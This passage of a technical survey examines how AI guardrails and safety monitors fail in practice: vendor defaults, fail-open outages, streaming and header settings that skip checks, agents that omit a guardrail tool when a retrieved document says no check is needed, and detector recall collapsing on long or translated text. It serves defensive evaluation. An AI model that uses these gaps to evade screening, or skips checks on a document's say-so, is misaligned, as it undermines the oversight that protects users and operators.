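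A mistake in the guardrail's identifier is much more visible, because it makes every Bedrock call fail in the accounts under the policy. This is disruptive, but no text goes through unscreened, and somebody will notice within minutes. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first, setting an alert for invalid policies and checking which policy is in effect on a sample of accounts. A test call also helps, because the response includes information about the enforced guardrail. The test calls that AWS suggests include two that stream their answers but no batch job, so a team that runs batch jobs should test those too.

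Automated Reasoning, a check that tests factual claims in a model's answer, does not work with compulsory organisation-wide or account-wide policies. The January guide warned that including it would cause calls to fail.

### Google Cloud's Model Armor

Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, can screen calls to the company's Gemini models. An administrator can require this screening with "floor settings", which apply a minimum level of protection to a project (Google's unit for one application or team). A program can also choose a saved set of filters, called a template, for an individual call.

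Google Cloud gives lower levels of an organisation more power than Amazon does. According to its *Configure floor settings*, as of August 2026, administrators can set a floor for the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. If these conflict, the most local one applies. A project can inherit the floor from above, define its own or choose "Disable", which removes the inherited rules for its Gemini calls. This change requires a particular administrator role, so the organisation can keep control by granting that role only to a central team. If the shop's analytics team holds the role for its own project, it can turn the screening off.

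A program can also replace the floor for one call by naming a template, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which describes the service as of October 2026. Google limits this risk by refusing to save a template less strict than the floor. It compares the two when somebody creates or changes a template, so a less strict template from before the floor existed may remain. The comparison also does not validate the settings for sensitive data, so a company that relies on the floor to catch card numbers should check whether its templates catch them too.

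The command that adds Gemini calls to the floor settings puts Model Armor in an "inspect only" mode, and the administrator needs a second command to make it block. Templates instead default to "inspect and block", according to Google Cloud's reference for a beta version of its programming library. An administrator who learned the product through templates could easily assume that floor settings block too.

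Model Armor also cannot return masked text to Gemini in this arrangement. If its personal-data filter finds the phone number in the kettle message, it can only block the whole message or let it through unchanged. This gives the shop a reason to leave the filter on "inspect only", because blocking would turn away every customer who asks for a call back.

### Microsoft's Azure content filters

Microsoft, by contrast, screens text-model calls by default. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* described a filter that covers four harm categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and blocks anything it rates as medium or high severity in both prompts and replies. Any customer can make the filter stricter or relax it to block only high-severity content. Turning it off, or using it only to label content without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval. At that time,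 only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

This minimum covers Microsoft's list of harms, which may not be the shop's main concern. The filter for personal data was a preview feature, off by default, and it checked only the model's replies, so a card number typed by a shopper would reach the model even with the filter on. Detection of instructions planted in documents was also off by default. Detection of direct attacks by the user was on, but any Microsoft customer could turn it off without approval.

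Azure customers attach a filter to a deployment, a model they have set up for use. A program can specify a different filter in a request header, which replaces the deployment's filter for that call. So if the shop has a strict filter for customers and a lax one for its fraud team, a program with access to the deployment could select the lax one. The shop can prevent this by keeping the lax filter where other programs can't select it. If a program specifies a filter that doesn't exist, Azure returns an error.

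Microsoft offers guardrail policies that set minimum controls across a subscription or a resource group, its larger administrative units. According to Microsoft's setup guide, users need at least the account owner role to change guardrails in the newer version of the Foundry portal.

Amazon's approach gives the central administrator the most control, because local teams can only add checks. Microsoft's approach better protects customers without a security team, because the filter is already on. Google's default leaves the most up to each project, but an administrator can get much of the same control over non-streaming calls by restricting the role and changing the mode.

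### Content that a running guardrail does not read

A call can count towards coverage even when the guardrail has read only part of it, and several products exclude some content by design.

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, an undated guide to a commercial gateway, says the gateway removes system prompts before it sends a conversation to a guardrail. The only exception is one outside product, which can read the system prompt but not change it. The gateway also applies no guardrails to text-to-speech, speech-to-text or live audio requests. Microsoft likewise leaves audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, out of its default safety settings. If the shop adds a telephone line to its assistant, it needs to screen the transcript as text, because the transcription call may not be screened.

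Model Armor's Gemini integration does not read uploaded documents, such as a PDF of the kettle invoice with the customer's address on it. Google advises sending the document to Model Armor directly. Google Cloud's *Overview* of the service, also undated, says Model Armor's integration with Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for company staff, reads documents but skips the images inside them.

TrueFoundry's gateway checks the whole conversation by default, but a caller can use a request header to limit the check to the last message or the last few. This is reasonable for a simple chat, because the gateway has already checked the earlier messages. But an agent may add several items at once, such as the result of an order lookup followed by the customer's next question, and a check on the last message alone would miss the lookup result. TrueFoundry recommends checking enough messages to include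 everything new, and the default setting avoids the problem.

Agents also exchange text with their tools, and a guardrail on the model may not cover that text. Microsoft acknowledges this gap and lets customers attach guardrails directly to agents. An agent without its own guardrail uses its model's. For each check in an agent's guardrail, the customer has to select which of four points it applies to. In an example from Microsoft's overview of guardrails, the agent's violence check covers what the user types and the final answer, but not the calls to tools or what the tools return. Someone who saw only that the agent had a violence check could easily think it covered all four.

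### Streamed answers

Vendors differ in how they check an answer that the customer starts reading before the model has finished it.

TrueFoundry's gateway does not run output guardrails on streamed answers, because they need the complete text. The calling program turns streaming on by setting `stream` to true. A developer on the shop's chat team could do this to make the assistant feel faster and, perhaps without knowing it, disable every output check on its answers. If 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 daily calls come from the chat window, and nothing else changes, output check coverage could fall from 90% to zero while input check coverage stayed at 90%.

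TrueFoundry suggests turning streaming off where output checks matter, or collecting the full answer in the customer's browser or app and checking it there. The second option is weaker because the customer controls the software that runs the check, and if the app displays text as it arrives, the customer sees the answer before it is checked. TrueFoundry's third option is to keep streaming and check only the input.

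Model Armor has a similar limit. Google lists the product's coverage on the Gemini platform as non-streaming only, and the integration works only with the `generateContent` method. The shop could get the check by using that method and waiting for the complete answer.

Azure's default resembles the sentence-by-sentence mode in *PLLuM*. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, as of April 2026, the service collects a chunk of the answer, checks it and releases it, then does the same with the next, so the customer reads only text that has passed the filter.

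Customers can instead choose an "asynchronous filter", which shows each word immediately while the check runs in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words of English. Many support replies are shorter than that, so a user could read an entire abusive answer before the warning arrived. Microsoft recommends this mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

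An application that uses the asynchronous filter has to be able to remove text from the screen after showing it. It also has to keep the connection open after the message that marks the end of the model's text, because the last filter result can arrive later, as it does in Microsoft's example of a harmless answer.

A gateway can also cut off a stream partway. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* documents a plugin that connects Kong's gateway to Google's service, and warns that unsafe content may appear briefly before the plugin ends the stream. Ending the stream limits how much the customer reads, but something as short as a 16-digit card number can still leak before the cutoff.

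### Checks that run alongside the model

A guardrail can also check a prompt while the model is already working on it. TrueFoundry does this for input validation, its term for checks that can block a prompt but not change it. If a prompt fails the check while the model is still running, the gateway cancels the call and the customer gets no answer. Other customers see only a small delay.

Cancelling the call before the answer reaches anyone is enough if the check is meant to prevent abusive answers, but not if it is meant to keep card numbers from the model provider, because the provider has already received the prompt. The second case is a bypass, even though the log will contain a "block" verdict for the call.

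TrueFoundry's guide contradicts itself about when input checks run. Its step-by-step account has input validation running in parallel with the model, but its warning about streaming says input guardrails always run before the gateway sends the request. The step-by-step account also covers only a check that fails while the model is still running, not what happens if a fast model finishes a short answer before the check does. With streaming, the customer might already be reading that answer by then.

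The documented remedy is a check that can rewrite the prompt, which TrueFoundry calls input mutation. These checks finish before the model call starts, so the gateway can mask a card number before the model receives it, but they add their full running time to the customer's wait. The gateway runs a tool only after every check on the tool call has passed.

### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail is a program, often running on another company's servers, and it will sometimes time out or return an error. When that happens, the system either blocks the request (failing closed) or lets it through unchecked (failing open).

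Model Armor's integration with Gemini fails open. Google states that the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region, and that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. This happens even when the service is set to "inspect and block", because that setting blocks only the violations Model Armor finds. However, a call does fail if the program names a template that does not exist in the region handling the call.

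TrueFoundry lets the customer choose what happens when a guardrail fails. "Enforce" blocks the request on a violation or an error. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks it on a violation but lets it through on an error. TrueFoundry calls the second setting the "safest default" because an outage at a guardrail provider will not take down the customer's application. But "Enforce" is safer for anyone whose personal data is in the prompt, and TrueFoundry recommends it where a customer needs strict compliance.

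A guardrail service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the shop fails open, no requests on its chat route are screened during those 43 minutes, although average coverage for the month is still 99.9%. If the shop fails closed, customers cannot use the assistant during that time. With three required guardrails from separate services, each equally reliable and failing independently, the assistant would be down for a little over two hours a month.

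The shop can choose differently for each check. A check on refunds can fail closed, since a customer can wait an hour for a £35 refund, while a check that keeps the assistant on topic can fail open without much harm. TrueFoundry's gateway allows this because the setting applies to each guardrail separately.

Ordinary traffic can cause errors too. Google's default limit is 1,200 Model Armor requests per minute for each project. If every exchange needs one request for the prompt and one for the reply, the limit allows 600 exchanges a minute, and a fast batch job in the same project could use them up. Google recommends estimating peak traffic, requesting a limit 20–30% above it, and having programs that reach the limit retry with increasing delays. Retries help with any short failure, because many calls are then checked a few seconds late instead of being blocked or let through unchecked.

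Microsoft's guide to configuring its filters does not cover what happens when a filter fails. AWS's guides to Bedrock enforcement explain what happens when an identifier is wrong, but not what happens during an outage. A team that depends on either product should ask the vendor, or simulate a failure where it can, before assuming that the product fails closed.

### Audit mode left on

In audit mode, a guardrail records violations but blocks nothing. TrueFoundry recommends starting in this mode, which is good advice. During a week of audit mode, the shop might discover, before it refuses any gardeners, that its word list flags every one who asks how to kill weeds.

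The danger is that nobody ends the trial. The guardrail checks every call, so coverage is 100%, and it logs the violations it correctly detects, but all of them still reach the model or the customer. A manager who looks only at coverage and detections would think the guardrail was working perfectly. To see the problem, the manager would also need to check the number of blocked requests, which is zero.

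This is more likely where audit mode is the default, as with Google's floor settings for Gemini calls. The results may not be visible either, because customers have to turn on Google's logging service to see what Model Armor found. An administrator who ran only the first command would have a guardrail that blocks nothing and whose findings nobody can see. To fix this, Google has administrators run a single command that changes the mode, then send a test prompt that breaks the rules. If blocking works, the response names Model Armor as the reason for the block.

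Microsoft makes this mistake harder to make for its four main harm categories, because a customer needs approval to label content without blocking it. TrueFoundry recommends moving from audit mode to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and then to "Enforce" where the rules have to be strict. TrueFoundry sets no time limit, so a team should choose a date for each change when the trial starts.

### Guardrails that somebody has to call

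Some guardrails report possible violations but block nothing, so the program's own code must decide what to do. Model Armor works this way when a program calls it directly. This gives developers flexibility, and Google recommends calling the service directly to screen documents. But the code has to make the call on every route, wait for the result and act on it. Omitting any of these steps has the same effect as having no guardrail, and only a missing call leaves a gap in Model Armor's records.

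An agent has another weak point if its developer provides the guardrail as a tool and relies on a prompt instruction to use it before answering. The check then runs only if the language model calls the tool. The model may skip it when a conversation gets long, or when a retrieved document includes a claim that no check is necessary. Developers cannot tell from the tool's log how often this happens.

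The remedy is to move the decision out of the agent. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's account of an AWS product, compares two ways of doing the same check. In the earlier one, the developer's program requested a score from AWS and applied its own threshold. In the newer one, the developer writes the threshold into a policy on AWS's AgentCore Gateway. The gateway calls the check and allows or denies the request, so the check doesn't depend on the agent calling it.

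### Defaults and failure behaviour compared

The table gives the date on which the documentation described each setting. "Not stated" means the vendor's guide to the setting does not cover guardrail outages.

| Product | Default | Who can switch off or weaken the check | Behaviour on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock, permission condition (March 2025) | Off until an administrator adds it | Whoever can edit the caller's permissions | Rejects a call that does not name the required guardrail; outage not stated |
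| AWS Bedrock, organisation-wide enforcement (April–May 2026) | Off; once on, covers all models and all input text in the chosen regions | The management account or an administrator it appoints | A wrong identifier makes all calls fail; outage not stated |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, floor settings for Gemini (August–October 2026) | Off; once on, inspects but does not block | Project staff with the floor-settings role; a caller can substitute a template | Fails open on an outage or internal error; a missing template makes the call fail |
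| Microsoft Azure content filters (December 2025) | On for text models, blocking medium and high severity | Any customer can relax it to high severity only; switching it off needs Microsoft's approval; a caller can name another filter | Not stated |
| TrueFoundry AI Gateway (undated) | Applies the guardrails in the customer's policies; no output checks on streamed answers | Whoever manages the policies; a caller can avoid output checks by streaming | The customer chooses to fail open or closed; audit mode always lets requests through |

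## Experiments on whether declared checks run

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) sent requests through a working system and deliberately broke parts of it to test checks inside the server that runs the model. In that server, a request can take the intended route, reach a working detector and still get a verdict based on someone else's text.

### How a score can end up with the wrong request

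A language-model server usually groups requests into a batch and adds one token to every reply at each step. The activations for a step form a table with one row per request, and a probe turns each row into a score. Replies differ in length, so when one ends, the server gives its row to the next waiting request instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. This is called continuous batching, and it is standard because it keeps the processor busy.

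Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check keeps a running average of the scores in row 3 and blocks the reply once the average passes 0.5. A customer's question about a kettle occupies row 3 for 300 tokens, each scoring 0.1. Then a harmful request takes over the row and scores 0.9 on every token. If the average is reset between requests, the check blocks the harmful reply at the first token. If it isn't reset, the reply can run for 300 tokens before the average reaches 0.5, and many replies are shorter than that. A harmless customer could also get the refusal meant for the previous one.

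The check inspected every token of the harmful reply, so this counts as a miss, but a better detector would not have prevented it.

Other ways of speeding up a server can stop a check from running. Some servers replay recorded sequences of processor operations without running the Python code that a probe may depend on. Others reuse stored results when they have already processed the opening of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that published reports on probes in production, including the papers on Anthropic's classifiers and Gemini's probes, do not describe how the systems keep each score matched to its request.

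### Three duties and three outcomes

Zhang and colleagues based their software's design on Linux, which follows the reference monitor tradition by calling installed security modules before it allows access to a file or program. Their software gives the server three duties.

The server has three tasks. First, it stores each request's scores under that request's own identifier, starting with an empty record and deleting it when the request ends. Second, it runs every evaluation that the operator's policy declares and records whether each one ran. Third, it holds the output back until the evaluations that cover it have finished, then releases only what they allow.

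A policy also sets a schedule. The "checkpoint" schedule evaluates a reply once, after 64 tokens (roughly 50 English words). The "anytime" schedule evaluates after every token and acts the first time a score crosses its threshold.

When a request ends, the server records one of three outcomes:

- **Completed:** every declared observation and evaluation took place. The server follows the decision.
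- **Not reached:** the reply ended before the scheduled evaluation. The operator has to choose in advance whether to release such replies or refuse them.
- **Failed:** an observation was missing, or an evaluation that was due did not run. The server fails closed and sends a fixed refusal.

A log with only the statuses "passed" and "blocked" would probably show a reply that ended too early as "passed". Software teams have a similar problem on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a required check there also counts as satisfied when its status is "skipped" or "neutral". Only "completed" should count toward the shop's coverage figure.

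### Breaking the system on purpose

To test the first duty, Zhang and colleagues sent each of 852 prompts through the server twice, with up to 128 requests in progress at once. They capped answers at 512 tokens so that rows would often pass from one request to another, which happened more than 1,500 times in each run with probes. They repeated the test with other settings and detectors.

| Test | Number | Result |
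|---|---|---|
| Requests in shared batches | 37,488 requests | No evidence or decision reached the wrong request |
| Starting in an unsupported configuration | 11 configurations | The software refused to start in all of them |
| Removing the capture of activations after startup | 384 requests | All failed closed |
| Dropping a single observation | 32 requests | All failed closed |
| Asking for answers of one or two sentences | 5,704 requests | "Not reached" appeared exactly when the answer ended before the check |

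Next they removed the protection by storing the scores by row and not clearing them when a new request arrived. They kept the same detector and rules. Under the anytime schedule, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. In 878 of these, the policy released a request it had previously refused from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Ordinary batching caused the changes, without any attack on the server.

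The checkpoint schedule failed closed on the affected requests because their records showed a missing observation or an evaluation that had not run. The anytime schedule had no check that detected the change. The records count observations without checking their values, so they can show that a score is missing but not necessarily that it belongs to another request. This is a good reason to store scores by request rather than rely on the records to catch the mistake.

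The 416 requests that failed closed are weaker evidence than 416 independent tests would be, because they repeat two kinds of fault under both schedules and in two modes of evaluation. The software's designers also chose the faults themselves, and had to switch off the startup check to introduce them. The 11 refusals to start also have a drawback. The software does not support dividing a model across several processors, or speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies, so many large services could not use it as it stands.

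On the server's normal settings, the two copies of a prompt got different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs, even though each decision used the right evidence. The server's arithmetic varies slightly with the other requests in the batch, which can push a borderline score across the threshold. In a slower mode that removes this variation, all 5,964 pairs agreed. So if a reviewer resends a blocked message and it goes through, that doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

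### How much harm the checks stopped

Zhang and colleagues separately measured how well the checks detected harm. Without the policy, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, gave harmful replies to 39.4% of 602 HarmBench prompts. With probes on the checkpoint schedule, this fell to 3.3%. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusals, false refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, or from 2 prompts to about 8. The anytime schedule usually acted much sooner but had higher rates of both harmful replies (5.5%) and false refusals (5.2%).

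Llama Guard 3, itself a guardrail model, classified the replies as harmful or not. HarmBench's own classifier was stricter, rating 50.1% of replies as harmful without the policy and 8.4% with it. Both classifiers show a large reduction, but the share of replies rated harmful with the policy is more than twice as high under HarmBench's.

The 852 prompts in the batching test appear to be the 602 from HarmBench and the 250 from XSTest. If so, the test included 1,204 HarmBench requests, and at the 39.4% rate the model alone would have answered about 474 of them harmfully. So probably no more than about half of the 878 released replies were harmful.

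The server kept at least 96% of its normal throughput, but only 35% to 49% when the researchers attached the same checkpoint policy with ordinary Python code, which forces the server into a slower mode. Speed matters for coverage too, because operators are tempted to switch off a check that slows everything down.

The effectiveness tests used only two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, and large commercial models may behave differently. Every test request was a single message, with no retrieved documents or tool results. The harmful prompts came from standard collections, so the 3.3% figure does not apply to people who study this detector and adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such people succeeded.

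Because the checkpoint schedule evaluates an answer only at token 64, it never checks shorter answers, such as "Yes, you can return the kettle within 30 days." The shop could refuse every such answer, which would make its assistant useless, or release them all unchecked. The anytime schedule avoids this choice but causes more false refusals. The checkpoint schedule also doesn't evaluate anything after token 64.

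A second guardrail that reads the finished reply would cover both gaps. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 in this way, with a different model as the judge, 3.3% of HarmBench replies were harmful and got through, compared with 1.7% for the checkpoint policy alone and 0.5% for the two together. The false refusal rate with both was 3.3%, barely higher than with the checkpoint policy alone.

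All of this applies only to requests that reach the server, because a control checks only what passes through the point where it is placed. Toyoda and colleagues confirmed this by comparing controls' records with what the operating system recorded.

### Proving to a customer that a check ran

Zhang and colleagues trust whoever operates the server. A customer may not want to, since a company can advertise a guardrail and leave it off. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a way for outsiders to verify that an advertised guardrail is running.

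The developer runs the agent and a public guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even its owner cannot alter unnoticed. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code. For each reply, the program adds a hash of the request and the reply, and the hardware signs both hashes. The customer computes the same hashes from the published guardrail code and the text they received. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, that code produced that reply. The developer's own prompts stay private.

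The researchers then tampered with the system by editing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, changing a byte of the signed statement in 100 and altering the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Running inside the sealed area made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower.

But Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in one of these tests, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a collection of real chats. The customer would still have had valid proof that the check ran on the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail for weaknesses. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

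### The same guardrail on longer text

In practice, a guardrail's recall depends heavily on the kind of text, although the coverage arithmetic treated it as a single number. Length is one of the clearest examples.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short safe and unsafe texts from 17 public test collections and surrounded them with sentences from Wikipedia. They had first removed every passage that any of a set of guardrails called unsafe, so the filler should not have changed the right verdict. The combined texts ran from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, and recall was lower at the longest length than at the shortest for all of them, by 50 percentage points on average. These are five of them:

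| Guardrail | Recall at 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

At the longest length, ShieldGemma flagged nothing at all, safe or unsafe. A dashboard would show full coverage and no false positives.

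WildGuard's collapse is partly due to invalid outputs. At that length, about 40% of its outputs were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. An operator who fails closed, blocking any text that doesn't get a valid verdict, would block those texts instead of missing them, but would also block many harmless documents.

A test made up mostly of short messages can hide the drop on long documents. If 90% of the shop's harmful content came in brief messages and 10% in very long documents, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 61% overall, only 5 points below its score on brief messages, but it would miss most of the harmful content in the documents.

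To find the cause, the researchers also filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. So the loss comes mostly from the unsafe part being a small share of the text, and less from length itself.

This suggests cutting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checking each one and flagging the whole text if any piece is flagged. With the piece size chosen by text length, the average F1 score of six guardrails (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) fell from 85.0 on the shortest texts to 79.4 on the longest. Without splitting, it fell from 82.7 to 40.2. Splitting takes more computation and gives the guardrail more chances to be wrong. A text of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of each other,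 it would flag nearly half of harmless texts of that length.

The texts are artificial, since few real documents have one harmful paragraph in the middle of encyclopedia text. Recall also fell by 33 to 41 points with real chats, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia as filler, so the effect does not depend on English encyclopedia text. The size of the effect in real long documents remains untested.

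A guardrail can also run without receiving the text it is supposed to check. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a guardrail that reads at most 256 tokens, on a task where it had to check an answer against a source passage. Because the passage came first, the limit cut off the question and answer in more than 60% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and in all longer inputs. The guardrail still returned a verdict in these cases.

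A little extra text can change a guardrail's verdict on a request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts attached, as they might be in an application that searches documents. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% for the most stable guardrail to 24% for the least stable. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one.

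A single extract caused most of this effect, and using more, up to ten, made little further difference for most guardrails. This differs from the steady decline that Chen and colleagues found, possibly because the extracts came in a standard template, which may make the request easy to find however much text surrounds it. Asking the guardrails to reason for longer, or telling them about the attached documents, helped only slightly. For the kettle request, it is probably safer to check the customer's message and each retrieved passage separately, before the application combines them.

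### The same guardrail in other languages

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guardrails that read the user's request, what the agent has done so far and the proposed tool call, then decide whether the agent may take that action. They took 1,220 steps with known right answers from simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, and translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

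Some verdicts change for trivial reasons, so the researchers also measured how often each guardrail's verdict changed when only the spacing differed, and subtracted this rate from the result. They used six sets of English rewordings to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

Translation changed up to 12.1% of a guardrail's verdicts. For the nine guardrails with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed was higher than in the spacing test by an average of 1.5 percentage points for French, rising to 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording the English had a smaller effect.

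The errors tended to differ with model size. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer unsafe actions when the request was in Amharic than when it was in English. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, caught about as many in both languages but blocked 5 percentage points more of the harmless actions in Amharic. A shop with Amharic-speaking customers would get weaker protection from the smaller model and more complaints with the larger one, and testing only in English would not show either problem.

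The largest commercial models' verdicts hardly changed across languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language, and even when the researchers removed the request. It was the strongest guardrail in the study, so the proposed action and its history must have been enough to judge these steps, though they would not be enough to decide whether a customer had asked for a refund.

The changes were concentrated in a few requests, which the averages don't show. When one request was translated into Turkish, a guardrail called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps in that task to blocking 92%. The benchmark contains only 58 different requests, so a few like this one strongly affect the totals.

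The experiment's design may also explain part of the effect. The extra changes occurred mostly where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, so the guardrail may have reacted to the mismatch between languages. An agent that wrote its notes in Turkish for a Turkish customer would not create this mismatch. Still, *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guardrails on African languages with written policies, also found the highest scores in English and calls them a "deceptive ceiling".

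### The same guardrail over a conversation

Two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how much of a long conversation a guardrail should read.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that uses a model's gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust the model. The paper reports AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In conversations with at least seven user messages, GradSafe's AUC was 0.86 when it read only the last one or two messages and 0.74 when it read the full history. The proposed explanation is that the longer text dilutes the signal, as with long documents.

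*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a different detector, which counted a conversation as harmful if it flagged any message in it. When given each message alone, the detector wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it was also given all the user's earlier messages, these rates fell to 22% and 4.2%.

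The experiments used different detectors and different conversations, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement. A team choosing how much of a conversation to send to its guardrail should test both settings with conversations as long as its customers'.

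## Production measurements of the cost and errors of universal screening

Test sets for guardrails often contain about as many harmful requests as harmless ones. Harmful requests are usually rare in live traffic, so when an accurate guardrail screens every request, most of those it blocks may still be harmless.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and screens them all with a guardrail that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The guardrail flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the requests it flags are harmful. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, it would flag 9 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones.

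Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%.

### A second check on what the first one flags

The service could use a cascade, which sends the 10,890 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them. If the second check has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, then 855 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones remain flagged, so 63% of those still flagged are harmful. The second check lets through 45 harmful requests that the first one caught, which lowers the cascade's recall to 85.5%.

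The cascade sends only 1.1% of traffic to its more expensive check. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) prices a small commercial model at $0.017 per 1,000 requests and a large one at $0.223. At those prices, screening a million requests a day would cost $223 with the large model alone and about $19 with the cascade.

However, the calculation understates the second check's errors. The 5% false-positive rate would normally come from a test on a broad mix of harmless requests, but in the cascade the second check receives only those that already looked suspicious, such as a nurse's question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated security testing, points out that the error rates of two stages multiply only if the stages err independently. Two models from the same family with different prompts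 tend to fail on the same inputs.

Suppose the second check repeats the first one's mistake on a fifth of the harmless requests it receives and judges the rest independently. Then about 2,400 harmless requests remain flagged:

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 855 | 500 | 63% |
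| Both checks, a fifth of the first one's mistakes repeated | 855 | 2,398 | 26% |

*Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, for example by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence or a fixed rule.

*SIRF* (2026) describes a commercial cascade in which a language model re-examines cases flagged by an older, cheaper model. The language model releases a case only when it is very confident. It cleared about 20% of the older model's false positives, whereas the second check in the worked example clears 95%. *SIRF* does not disclose traffic volumes, exact thresholds or confidence intervals, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's error rates.

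A small test also cannot show that a false-positive rate is low enough for production. In the study that supplied the prices, the system raised no false alarms on 150 harmless requests, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or about 25,000 false alarms on the million-request day. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.05%, a team would need no false alarms on about 7,700 harmless requests, a number that live traffic easily supplies.

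### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, screened prompts and answers with separate classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. On a day with a million harmless requests, that would be about 3,800 extra refusals.

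In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described the successor, a cascade aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic made by retraining its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The verdict then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low because crossing it triggers only a second check, not a refusal.

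The paper compares four designs. A "serious weakness" here means a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
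| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The table shows that running even a small classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which read about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses one unit per exchange, then 100 exchanges take 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. With a probe as the first stage, which uses negligible compute, the second classifier read 5.5% of the traffic. That takes 5.5 units per 100 exchanges instead of 43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

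The live figures for the final design come from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. On the million-request day, it would have escalated 55,000 requests and flagged 500. A system that refuses requests might flag more, since some users would rephrase and try again.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the figure is an upper limit on wrong flags. It doesn't measure recall, which can be estimated only by labelling a sample of the traffic that passed.

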